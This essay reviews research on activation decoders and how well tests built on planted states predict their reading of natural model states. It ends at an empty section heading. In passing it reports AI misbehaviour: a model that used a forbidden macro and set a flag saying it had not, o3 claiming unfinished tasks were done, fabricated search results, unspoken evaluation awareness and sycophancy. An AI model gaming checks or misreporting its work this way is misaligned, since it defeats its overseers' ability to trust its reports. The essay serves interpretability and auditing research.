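# Which difficulty settings in planted-state tests predict how well activation decoders read natural model states

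## What activation decoders do and why they are tested on planted states

An activation decoder takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns statements about them in ordinary language. Interpretability researchers build decoders mainly to audit models, since a model can carry information that never appears in its output. A decoder's answers are hard to check because no reference gives the meaning of an activation. Most published tests therefore use planted states, which researchers put into the model themselves so that they know what the decoder should report. It is largely unsettled whether a decoder that does well on planted states will also do well on natural states, which researchers did not put there. This may depend on how strong the planted states were, how the model acquired them, where the information was located and how new it was.

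### From activation to text

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, typically several thousand. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. This running total is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer and one token position. The information in it changes from layer to layer. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) decoded the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The text went from "Great Britain" to "the Great Depression" and only then to Alexander.

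*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure with a film review. The target model, meaning the model under study, processes the review, and a script copies its activations at three token positions in layer 18. A second model then receives a prompt that states the layer number, contains three question marks as placeholders, and asks whether the sentiment is positive. While the second model processes this prompt, the script adds the three copied vectors at the placeholder positions. The second model then writes its answer without ever receiving the review itself.

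The insertion follows a formula. If h is the second model's own activation at a placeholder and v the copied one, the new activation is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The copied vector keeps its direction and takes on the length of the vector it joins. This has a consequence for planted tests that is easy to miss: the decoder gets no information about how long the original activation was. If a researcher plants a concept by adding a vector to the target model's activation, the decoder can pick it up only so far as the addition turns the total in a new direction.

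### How researchers build and train decoders

Patchscopes, the oldest of the relevant methods, does not train the decoder. Ghandeharioun and colleagues insert the activation into an ordinary model's prompt at a chosen position and layer, for instance in place of the X in "Tell me facts about X", and let the model continue. This model does not see the activation's original prompt, so nothing else from that prompt can reach the answer. However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the model's later layers can add knowledge, so the answer may contain information that was not in the activation.

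An unmodified model has also never processed a foreign activation in that slot. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) addresses this by fine-tuning the decoder on the decoding task itself, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, explains. The researchers put an instruction, such as one to adopt a persona, in front of a user message and collected activations while the target model processed the result. They had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction, then trained a copy of the target model to give those answers from the activations. The labels come from text the researchers wrote, which makes them easy to produce but also limits them.

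An Activation Oracle (AO) is a decoder of the same kind with a broader training diet, meant to handle any question. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples:

- 64,000 question-and-answer examples about system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), from the *LatentQA* data;
- 336,000 yes/no questions that they made from seven existing classification datasets, on matters such as sentiment, verb tense or whether a statement is true;
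- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or just after the activation, half from web pages and half from chat logs.

They took activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of the target model's depth, always from the model before any fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model often used in this literature, training took about ten hours on one H100 chip. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) later criticized the *LatentQA* training data. They think many of its answers are hard to retrieve from the activations at all, so training on them may reward vagueness and guessing. They replaced this data with questions about the later part of the target model's own written reasoning, which the oracle had to answer from activations in the earlier part. The chance-adjusted score on their test suite rose from 0.244 to 0.310. It rose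 to 0.435 with further changes, including using activations from several layers at once and inserting them more strongly.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are trained mostly without labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The verbalizer receives an activation h with a fixed request to describe it, and writes a text z. The reconstructor receives only z and produces an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that help the reconstructor get closer to h. The verbalizer produced nonsense when trained this way from the start, so the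 team first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The paper reports quality as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. Training on the summaries alone achieved 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well on reconstruction and still be false, because the score compares vectors and does not check the description's claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection at length. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early case in which descriptions from a closely related decoder by Chalnev picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes (small classifiers)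 sorted the same activations into categories better than the decoder did. A verbalizer could also, in principle, score well by copying the text that produced the activation.

In all the trained families, the decoder is usually a copy of the target model, but it need not be. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a Qwen decoder that handles activations from Llama and other models through a trained adapter. Any decoder has learned habits of its own, which can distort a test in either direction. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that hint at a secret word without saying it. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the word 94% of the time, while one trained on a model hiding that word named it only 35% of the time, although probes could still find the word inside the oracle.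 Anthropic's researchers worry about the opposite error. In their example, a target model represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle might make that inference itself and report it as the target's. A score therefore depends on both the decoder and the state, and a state that is hard for one decoder may be easy for another.

### Planted and natural states

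A planted state is one that researchers put into a model on purpose, by adding a vector, writing a prompt or fine-tuning. A natural state arises from the model's ordinary training and use, and can have the same kind of content. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness, cases where the model represents its situation as a test without mentioning this. They could not mark the NLA's descriptions right or wrong, because nobody can observe how the model represents its situation. Instead, they compared test transcripts with real usage, steered the model's activations, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Each of these should raise or lower evaluation awareness, and the NLA's readings moved as expected each time. This is decent evidence that the readings track something real, but it does not measure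 the accuracy of any single description.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies the same subject using a planted state. A model organism is a model fine-tuned to have a known unusual property so that researchers can test methods on it. Here, the researchers gave an AO activations from three depths and asked whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They put the two options in both orders in case the AO favoured whichever came last. Both this study and benchmarks such as AuditBench use model organisms because whoever planted the behaviour knows the correct answer.

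Planted and natural states are not always easy to separate, since somebody has to write the prompt even for a natural one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a small square, then one more with a wrong option marked. When the model got that last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to learn whether it had caused the error. The mark is planted, but the decoder has to report its influence on the model. Nobody wrote that influence into the prompt or trained it in, so it makes sense to count it as natural.

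Planting a state gives researchers a known answer to check the decoder against, but the state may be less realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) notes that tests on models with planted states implicitly assume that these models resemble deployed ones, and that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuned models change along only a few dimensions of behaviour, whereas real training changes many things at once. A planted state may thus be stronger than a natural one, because the training data repeated a single point, or simpler, because it is one fact or one habit. It may also be more familiar, because a secret word like "moon" gives the decoder a ready name to produce, whereas a half-formed suspicion about a user's motives has no such name.

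For these reasons, planted tests probably often overstate how well decoders read natural states. But they could also understate it. AOs train only on activations from the ordinary model, so natural states in that model are more familiar to them than states planted by fine-tuning. Both the size and the direction of the gap between planted and natural scores have to be measured.

### Four axes of difficulty

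A difficulty axis is a property of a test state that can vary in degree or kind and may affect how hard the state is to decode. Four of these axes come up repeatedly.

**Strength** is how large a part the state plays in the activation, or in the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing vary the state's part in the activation directly. They built vectors for 58 concepts and added them at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B, scaled to different multiples of the median activation length in that layer. For a fine-tuned habit, strength is usually measured by how often the model shows the habit when the occasion arises. The two measures can disagree, so a test report should state which one it used.

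**Acquisition route** is the process by which the model came to have the state. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models a preference for Italian food. Some methods used chat demonstrations, others used synthetic documents describing the preference, and one incorporated the preference into the model's original post-training data. They adjusted the training so that the seven versions showed the preference about equally often, which separates acquisition route from behavioural strength.

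The third axis, **context or weights**, is where the information is when the decoder gets its activation. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, one model receives a hidden instruction in its prompt, encoded in a form it has learned to decipher. Another has learned during fine-tuning that its users are of one gender, which no prompt mentions. This axis overlaps with route because prompting puts information in context and fine-tuning puts it in the weights, so it is cleaner to use "route" only for differences between ways of training.

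**Concept novelty** is how much the content differs from what the model had already learned. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, one of whom might be a Maria Silva who likes pizza. Any language model has already learned the concept of pizza, so only its link to Maria Silva is new. A concept with no existing name would be novel in a stronger sense, and a test that doesn't separate these two kinds of novelty will be hard to interpret.

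### Explaining the gap and ranking the states

A difficulty axis can be useful in two ways. It may explain why decoders score higher, on average, on planted states than on natural ones, or it may help predict whether a decoder will do well on a particular natural state from where that state lies on the axis. It is easy to mistake evidence for one use for evidence for the other.

Suppose a decoder's score on a state is a + b·x plus other influences unrelated to x, where x is the state's position on the axis and b is the number of points gained per unit of x. The axis then contributes b times the difference between the planted and natural averages of x to the gap in average scores. How well the axis ranks natural states depends also on how much x varies among them. Across natural states, the correlation between x and the score is b times the standard deviation of x, divided by the standard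 deviation of the scores.

In a hypothetical example, b is 5 points per unit of strength, and planted states average 8 units while natural ones average 2. Strength then explains a gap of 30 points. But if the natural states' strengths have a standard deviation of only 0.2 units, while their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation is 5 × 0.2 / 15, or about 0.07. Strength therefore explains a large gap between planted and natural states but barely predicts which natural states score higher. Novelty would explain none of the gap if planted and natural states were equally novel on average, yet it could still predict scores among natural states if they differed a lot in novelty. Both calculations also assume that b is the same for natural states as for planted ones, though researchers can estimate b properly only where they control x.

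People need the gap to decide how much to discount a benchmark score, while an auditor needs the ranking to decide which of a decoder's answers about, say, ten natural states to trust.

*The Model Organism Lottery* gives a reason for caution about the second use. Szablewski and colleagues found that working the quirk into original post-training, a realistic route, gave the lowest or nearly the lowest AO scores for every quirk and both base models they tried. But the overall ranking of training methods rarely carried over from one quirk or base model to another. All of these states were planted, and the ranking did not hold even between a false belief about cake and a fondness for Italian food. It seems optimistic to expect it to hold for natural states, but this is an inference and nobody has measured it.

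As of October 2026, no published study appears to vary planted states along these axes, score the same decoder on natural states, and check whether either the gap or the ranking comes out as predicted. The closest is by Bazzani and Mossing, who ran NLAs on planted and natural states in the same model and tracked the scores, averaged over twelve runs, through 500 rounds of training. All the scores improved for the first 100 rounds. After that, scores on the two planted tests, secret words and injected vectors, kept improving for most of the training. Scores for detecting the misleading mark and for inferring a blog author's age from activations stayed flat, and scores for inferring the period of an old book fell. Bazzani and Mossing compared stages of a decoder's training rather than states of differing difficulty, and they did not set out to test any of the four axes. Still, choosing the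 best NLA by planted scores alone would have meant training past the point where it was best at dating books.

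## Choosing natural states whose content is partly known

Researchers need anchors to check whether planted tests predict a decoder's success on natural states. An anchor is a natural state they know enough about, without using any decoder, to score a decoder's answer. Few states fully qualify, so it helps to specify what each one lacks.

Researchers need access to the model's activations, either through open weights or by working at a laboratory that has them. The model must also do something observable that serves as a behavioural label, such as refusing a request. Behaviour alone is weak evidence of what happens inside the model, so an anchor also needs internal evidence from a source other than a decoder. This could be a probe, a steering experiment (adding a direction to the activations and observing the behaviour) or the training data. Finally, an anchor needs matched cases where the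 state is absent but the text is nearly the same. Otherwise a decoder can succeed by text inversion, reconstructing the words near the activation and guessing the state from those.

Natural states can be matched down to the exact words. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, which tests the published AOs on safety-related tasks, gave Qwen3-32B 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a key quantity. For example, the complete version of one problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete version gave only its area. The researchers picked 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning on the complete problems, such as "That means we only need to", and spliced them word for word into its reasoning on the incomplete ones. The decoder received activations over identical words in both cases, so only the model's state could differ. However, the model did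 not choose the spliced words itself, and its confusion may be weaker there than where it wrote freely.

### Three kinds of truth

A label can be correct without describing the activation it is assigned to. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* sorts claims by what they would have to be checked against. Claims about the input, such as "the user asks about trademark compliance", are checked against the conversation, and claims about the hidden state against the activation. Claims about the whole process concern everything that happens while the model runs, including what it plans or intends.

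The middle category has a formal definition. Let π be one run of the model, with its weights, its input and its computation, and let A(π) be the set of all claims that are true of that run. The claims that an activation h settles are then

A_h(h) = ⋂ { A(π′) : π′ produces h }

The symbol ⋂ means that a claim counts only if it is true of every run that would produce exactly this activation. Suppose the user is called James, but the model would have produced the same activation for a user called John. The claim that the user is called James is then true of the input but doesn't count, because no decoder could be expected to determine the name from that activation.

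Input truths are easy to label because anyone can check them against the transcript, but that also makes them the least useful to test, since a model that simply reads the transcript would do at least as well as a decoder. Labels for natural states are mostly about the process ("the user's opinion changed the answer"), and the activation the decoder receives may not contain that information. Attention, which moves information between token positions, can also carry it to later tokens without passing through that activation. When a decoder gives the wrong answer, the decoder may be at fault, or the activation may not have contained the information. If a probe finds the state in the same activations, on examples it did not train on, the information was there. If the probe also fails, the information may still have been there in a form the probe could not detect.

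### Refusal

Refusal is probably the best understood of the candidates. It is easy to label, since a chat model usually either helps with a harmful request or declines. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Adding or removing the resulting direction changed whether the model refused. Later studies found more than one refusal direction and separated the detection of harm from the decision to refuse.

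A direction that changes behaviour when researchers push activations along it may not be one the model uses on its own. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed the refusal direction at layer 15 and looked for the earlier connections between model components that determine each token's coordinate, a single number for how far its activation extends along that direction. They measured refusal as log-odds at the end of the prompt, where a positive value means refusal is more likely than not.

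The log-odds averaged 4.94 on 64 harmful prompts. Disabling the 3,000 most important of about 261,000 connections lowered the average to −9.73, whereas disabling random sets of connections left it between 4.55 and 4.70. With the important connections still disabled, restoring only the coordinate at each prompt token raised the average to 4.10, recovering 94.2% of the drop.

So one number per token carries most of what these connections contribute to refusal, and this was shown without using a decoder. The result applies to one model, at the end of the prompt, and to the damage done by one intervention. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu say they do not claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional. The model's reason for refusing also remains unknown. The circuit evidence can therefore support a decoder's report that the model is about to refuse, but it can neither support nor refute an added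 claim that the model considers the request illegal.

Refusal is difficult to use as an anchor because refused and granted prompts are hard to match. Harmful and harmless prompts use different words, so a decoder can predict refusal from the topic. Sampling several replies to one borderline prompt doesn't solve this, because the activation at the end of the prompt is the same for every reply. The pressure test in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) is a more promising source. In that test, models received the same harmful requests with and without a fixed suffix urging compliance. A test builder could use only prompts with the suffix and compare requests that the model refuses with similar ones that it grants. The prompts in both groups would then end with the same words, but the model's behaviour would differ.

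### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is harder to label than refusal because agreeing with a user is often right. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* deals with this by comparing the model's answers with and without the user's opinion. The researchers asked Qwen3-32B to choose between two answers to everyday moral dilemmas from the Scruples dataset. They then added a hint that stated the user's preference, and kept about 200 prompts for which the hint reliably flipped the answer.

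They used these to build a dataset of ten cases with the hint and ten without, though their description doesn't make clear whether that means ten for each prompt or ten overall. The model consistently chose answer A without the hint and answer B with it, and its reasons for B never mentioned the user's preference. The comparison shows that the hint caused the change in answer, which a reader would not learn from the reasoning alone. Activations from the prompt are a poor test, however, because the prompt contains the hint. Activations from late in the reasoning are better, though they may still carry a trace of the hint's wording.

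The label has two weaknesses. Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, so a flip shows that the user influenced the model but not that the answer got worse. The two groups also differ in which answer the reasoning defends, and a classifier might detect that difference instead of sycophancy. Researchers could control for this difference by adding cases where the user prefers the answer the model gives anyway, and cases where the model chooses the less usual answer without any hint.

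It is also uncertain how clearly the activations contain the state. The researchers' probe reached an AUC of 0.77, but they scored it on its own training data, so its AUC on new prompts is probably lower. The AOs did little better than guessing, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, counts this against them. That may be right, but the case would be much stronger if a probe also did well on new prompts.

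Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used better controls on a simpler kind of sycophancy. In their data, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees with it or corrects it. Among the non-sycophantic replies, 29% also agree, because the professor is right. A probe that has only learned to recognise agreement therefore misclassifies these replies. However, the replies come from an existing dataset, so the probe reads how Llama-3.1-8B processes a sycophantic reply, which may differ from how the model decides to write one.

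Bajwa and Poesio also compared logistic regression with the difference between average activations as ways of finding a direction. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression was better for detecting the behaviour and the difference in averages was better for steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data. Good detection and good steering are therefore separate pieces of evidence for an anchor, and a test builder should want both.

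Mechanistic research suggests that sycophancy is more spread out than refusal. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct paired instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and one for the opposite. Steering along a direction taken from the prompts closed 54.5% of the behavioural gap between the two, steering along one taken from the responses closed 21.0%, and using both closed 74.9%. Replacing only the coordinate along the response direction explained less than a third of the instructions' effect. They found a compact set of connections through which steering takes effect, but no small set that both reproduced the coordinate and strongly changed behaviour. A decoder that reads a sycophancy direction perfectly could therefore still miss most of the state. Because the instructions planted this sycophancy, the result may not hold for spontaneous sycophancy.

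*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studies another kind, in which a model gives a correct answer and abandons it when the user objects. The most steerable signal was in a subset of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. These heads attended to the user's objection and to the model's sycophantic reply. Most decoders read the residual stream, where the signal may be harder to find because the output of these heads is mixed with everything else.

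Wang and colleagues found single features that influence sycophancy in three Qwen3.5 base models. In the smallest, strengthening the feature turned 87.7% of independent answers sycophantic, but suppressing it made only 57.4% of sycophantic answers independent. Their training method for the largest model cut sycophancy by 62% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while direct refusals rose by only 2.1% in relative terms. Refusal and sycophancy therefore seem separate enough to count as two anchors.

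Together, these results don't establish a single state, because flattery, caving in to an objection and siding with a user on a moral question may work differently inside a model, and the studies used different models. The Scruples cases have the best natural label, but the best mechanistic evidence comes from sycophancy that researchers produced with instructions.

### Censored topics in Chinese models

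Developers in China train many open-weight models not to discuss certain political subjects truthfully. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used this censorship to test methods that try to recover what a model conceals. They worked mainly with Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen3 model that also processes images.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers for accuracy. The researchers selected 100 of the lowest-scoring questions, with a cap per topic, and set ten aside for tuning their methods. For the other 90, they collected 20 answers each from GPT-4.1-mini, which answers such questions accurately and is roughly as capable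 as the Qwen models. They split these answers into single facts, removed duplicates, had Gemini 3 Flash check the rest, and kept only facts that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers. More than 1,500 facts remained.

These facts describe the world, and an anchor needs a fact about the model. Casademunt and colleagues have several kinds of evidence that the models know what they deny:

- The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly.
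- They answer truthfully more often when the chat format is removed, or when the prompt includes earlier truthful answers on other subjects.
- Fine-tuning on honesty data unrelated to the censored topics has a similar effect.
- When asked to judge their own answers, the models spot the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model does.

Together, this is convincing evidence that the model knows about the topics in general, but weaker evidence that it knows each of the 1,500 facts. A model might know that soldiers fired on protesters without knowing which symbols people use to commemorate them. A test builder could keep only the facts that the model states in at least some of its answers.

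It is also uncertain what the model retrieves when it denies a fact, because knowledge can be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations for a particular answer. Casademunt and colleagues found that probes trained on unrelated true and false statements could detect the false answers quite well. This suggests that the activations carry some information about falsehood, but not that they contain the denied fact. This uncertainty is especially important for decoders built from Qwen, which may already store the censored facts and supply them without reading the activations.

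### Quirks with a known cause

A quirk is more useful as an anchor if someone has traced its cause in training. Developers document many odd behaviours without tracing their causes, and these reports provide little more than a behavioural label. For example, Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that made up search results and an OpenAI model, o3, that claimed to have finished tasks it had not done.

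Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced a case in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. They studied five transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the switch and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. The user's message in the Russian example mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced vodka with champagne.

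The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language. The team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language, and they later found such examples. These examples are good independent evidence for the cause of the behaviour, although retraining without them would be a stronger test. They do not establish that the model represents "this user is really Russian" at a particular token, because the same data could cause a general tendency to produce Russian. Anthropic also holds the checkpoint and the data, so outsiders cannot use the case.

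Another quirk has no known training cause, but there is better evidence about its mechanism. In automated tests, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one example, the user asked for a calculation whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the NLA, the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this explanation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it contributed more to the answer than the feature for numbers ending in 92 from the tool's output. Running the same prompt with a tool that returns 491 would give a natural control.

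Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found what looked like hidden reasoning about a grader in Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, but it used one and set a variable indicating that it hadn't. This behaviour was recorded, but the evidence that the model was reasoning about a grader comes from the NLA, so the case is unsuitable for testing an NLA.

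A toy version of the problem is more useful. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt containing a formula that rewards even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without the formula it always gave an odd one. This shows that the formula changes the answer, much as the Scruples hint does, but not whether the model represents the formula as a test, a grader or a second instruction. The researchers also warn that the effect is brittle.

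### Two harder cases

Unspoken evaluation awareness is harder because nobody can observe it directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and marked the response as aware if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work at Anthropic, and both were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never expressed suspicion in its text.

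These percentages depend on the arbitrary choice to sample 50 tokens and to count a single hit. The researchers say that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The rewritten prompts from the same audit are more useful as labels, because a test prompt and its more realistic version have an expected order, and researchers can score a decoder on whether it gets that order right.

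The model's own written statements may be a better source of labels. In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA found awareness less often than the model expressed it. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. A test builder could compare activations from shortly before such a statement with activations from similar passages where no suspicion follows. The statement might not reflect the model's internal state perfectly, but the label would not depend on a decoder.

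*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* adds evidence from outside Anthropic. It describes a direction for automated grading in the open model Qwen3.6-27B, computed from pairs of contrasting prompts. Steering along this direction changed how often the model lied, exploited flaws in its tasks or acted violently in test scenarios. This makes it more plausible that models have internal states about grading that affect their behaviour. But the researchers created the contrast with prompts, so the work doesn't show when the state arises by itself.

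Mathematics without written reasoning has the opposite problem, because the final answer is easy to check but the steps are not. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* includes arithmetic problems that Qwen3-32B had to answer immediately, with activations taken before the first digit. The correct label in such a test is the number the model then writes, even if that answer is wrong.

Intermediate results are much less certain. A model asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 might add them one by one, multiply 10 by 11 and halve the result, or recall 55 from memory. If a decoder reports 110 as an intermediate value, the report is plausible whether or not the model computed it. A decoder that has recovered the problem and the answer could also work out 110 on its own. On harder problems the model may be guessing, in which case there are no steps to find.

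Researchers could test the supposed intermediate value by changing it inside the model and checking whether the answer changes to match. For example, replacing 110 with 120 should lead to 60. A wrong answer becoming right would not be enough, since almost any disturbance might cause that. They would also need to compare the edit with equally large changes taken from unrelated problems. The attribution graphs for the ignored tool result come closest to this kind of evidence, but they show a finished answer computed early, not the steps that led to it.

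### Grading the anchors

The grades below are judgements about how well independent evidence supports each kind of truth. Evidence that comes only from a decoder does not count.

| Natural state | About the input | About the hidden state | About the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Good: the request is visible | Good: one coordinate carries most of the tested effect | Partial: the reason for refusing is unknown |
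| Sycophancy on Scruples | Good: the hint is present or absent | Weak: the probe was scored on its training data | Good: the hint changes the answer |
| Censored topics | Good: the question is visible | Partial: probes detect false answers, not the denied facts | Partial: the models know the topics, but perhaps not every fact |
| Language switching | Good: the prompt is in English | Weak: most of the evidence comes from the NLA | Partial: matching training data, but no retraining test |
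| Ignored tool result | Good: the tool's output is visible | Good: attribution graphs find the earlier answer | Partial: detailed evidence from one example |
| Hidden reward formula | Good: the formula is visible | Weak: the internal evidence depends on the NLA | Good: the formula changes the answer |
| Evaluation awareness | Good: the source of the transcript is known | Weak: steering shows a related direction | Weak: only the expected direction of change is known |
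| Unwritten mathematics | Good: the problem is visible | Weak: the final answer may not be settled yet | Weak: several routes lead to the same answer |

How to interpret a failure depends on the middle column. If a decoder misses an upcoming refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that counts against the decoder, because the refusal coordinate is known to be in the activations. If it misses the hint's influence on a Scruples answer, the information may not have been in the activations it received. A correct answer is informative in both cases if the controls rule out guessing from the text.

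### Why a decoder's output cannot serve as the label

Labels taken from the decoder can't replace independent ones, because the decoder's descriptions can be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* explicitly assumes that an NLA's description is true and creates a false rival by changing one claim, for example from trademark to copyright, so that the new claim has no support in the conversation. This is a reasonable way to study whether the reconstructor can tell the two apart, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't solve the labelling problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stays roughly flat during training, so some of the descriptions assumed to be true are likely to be false. Claims about the model's own processing can't be checked against a transcript.

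Using a second decoder as the judge is only slightly better. Two decoders that are copies of the same target model may agree because they share its knowledge and tendencies. Steering can also be less independent than it looks. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes ahead, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later looked for the same planning in Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an NLA description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered along the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time. This is causal evidence, but it relies on a reconstructor trained together with the verbalizer. The Haiku finding is more independent, though it concerns a different model.

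A subtler circularity comes from how researchers choose their cases. The team looked for faulty translations in the training data because the NLA's output had pointed to the user's native language. If the output had been irrelevant, the team might never have found the cause, and the case could not have served as an anchor. A collection of such cases will make the decoder that found them look better than it is. The ignored tool results are safer in this respect because behavioural tests found them first. Researchers building a set of anchors should choose the cases and write down the labels before running any decoder, and should keep the cases in which the decoder finds nothing.

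## Scoring a decoder on a natural state

Even when the label is sound, a decoder's score can mislead in several ways, each of which needs its own control. A right answer may not show that the decoder read the activation. The decoder may have reconstructed the nearby text and answered from that, or it may have been able to answer correctly without the activation. A vague answer can be right for almost any activation. Scores can also be too low, because a decoder that nearly always answers "no" will seem to have read nothing, even if it assigns "yes" a higher probability when "yes" is correct.

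Much of the evidence comes from two studies of the activation oracles that Karvonen and colleagues designed. In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported mostly failures on natural states in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. Bauer and colleagues replied in June with improved oracles and a test suite called AObench, and argued that the scoring was part of the problem.

### Reconstructing the nearby text

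AOs are likely to be good at text inversion, because more than half of the training examples Karvonen and colleagues used involve recovering nearby words. Jakkli and colleagues measured this skill on a model's written reasoning, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed words. The AO scored 0.45 on the preceding tokens, while a language model given only the text at the same positions scored 0.20. So if the text just before an activation mentions modular arithmetic, and the AO describes the model as uncertain about modular arithmetic, the AO may only have recovered the phrase.

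The control keeps the tokens whose activations are decoded the same and changes what came before them. Jakkli and colleagues did this with the 54 neutral phrases they spliced from reasoning on complete problems into reasoning on incomplete ones. When asked whether the model was missing any information, the AO answered yes in 59% of cases when the problem was complete and in 78% when the problem was incomplete and the model reasoned freely. With the spliced phrases, the figure fell to 57%, even though the problem was still incomplete. The AO's classification was the same in 53 of the 54 identical-token pairs, and it never named the missing item, although the study's summary reports one success.

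The AO was apparently responding to visible signs of confusion in the freely written text, but the test doesn't prove that it can't detect anything else. A yes/no classification can stay the same while the underlying probability shifts. The study also reports no probe for this task, so the activations over the spliced phrases may not have contained the information.

AObench includes a test of the same design, which checks whether an oracle gives meaningfully different answers when the same tokens come from different contexts. Bauer and colleagues consider the test relatively clean and report a significant improvement on it. An answer can change without becoming correct, so a test used as an anchor should require the answer to change in the direction that the label predicts.

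Jakkli and colleagues used a harder version of this control to study backtracking, where a reasoning model stops to recheck or revise its work. They collected 2,300 such moments from Qwen3-32B's arithmetic, choosing those where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious, and asked the AO what the model was uncertain about. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. They then removed every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 5%.

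They also took cases where the AO had been right and rewrote the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, without changing the tokens whose activations the AO read. In one example, the model checks that 17 × 23 = 391, using an algebraic identity in the original reasoning and checking only the last digit in the edited version. Both versions end in ". Wait,", and the AO received activations from only those tokens. Its answer changed from algebraic identities to uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit".

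Across 15 edited cases, the AO updated its answer correctly in eight, kept its old answer in five and changed to a wrong one in two. In all eight successes, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens it received. This repetition shows that the AO was using the activations, since nothing in ". Wait," refers to digits, but it is usually counted against the AO. The AO read information that attention had carried forward, and that information was also in the transcript. Testing whether a decoder uses the activation therefore requires a different control from testing whether it adds anything to the transcript.

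### What the decoder already knows

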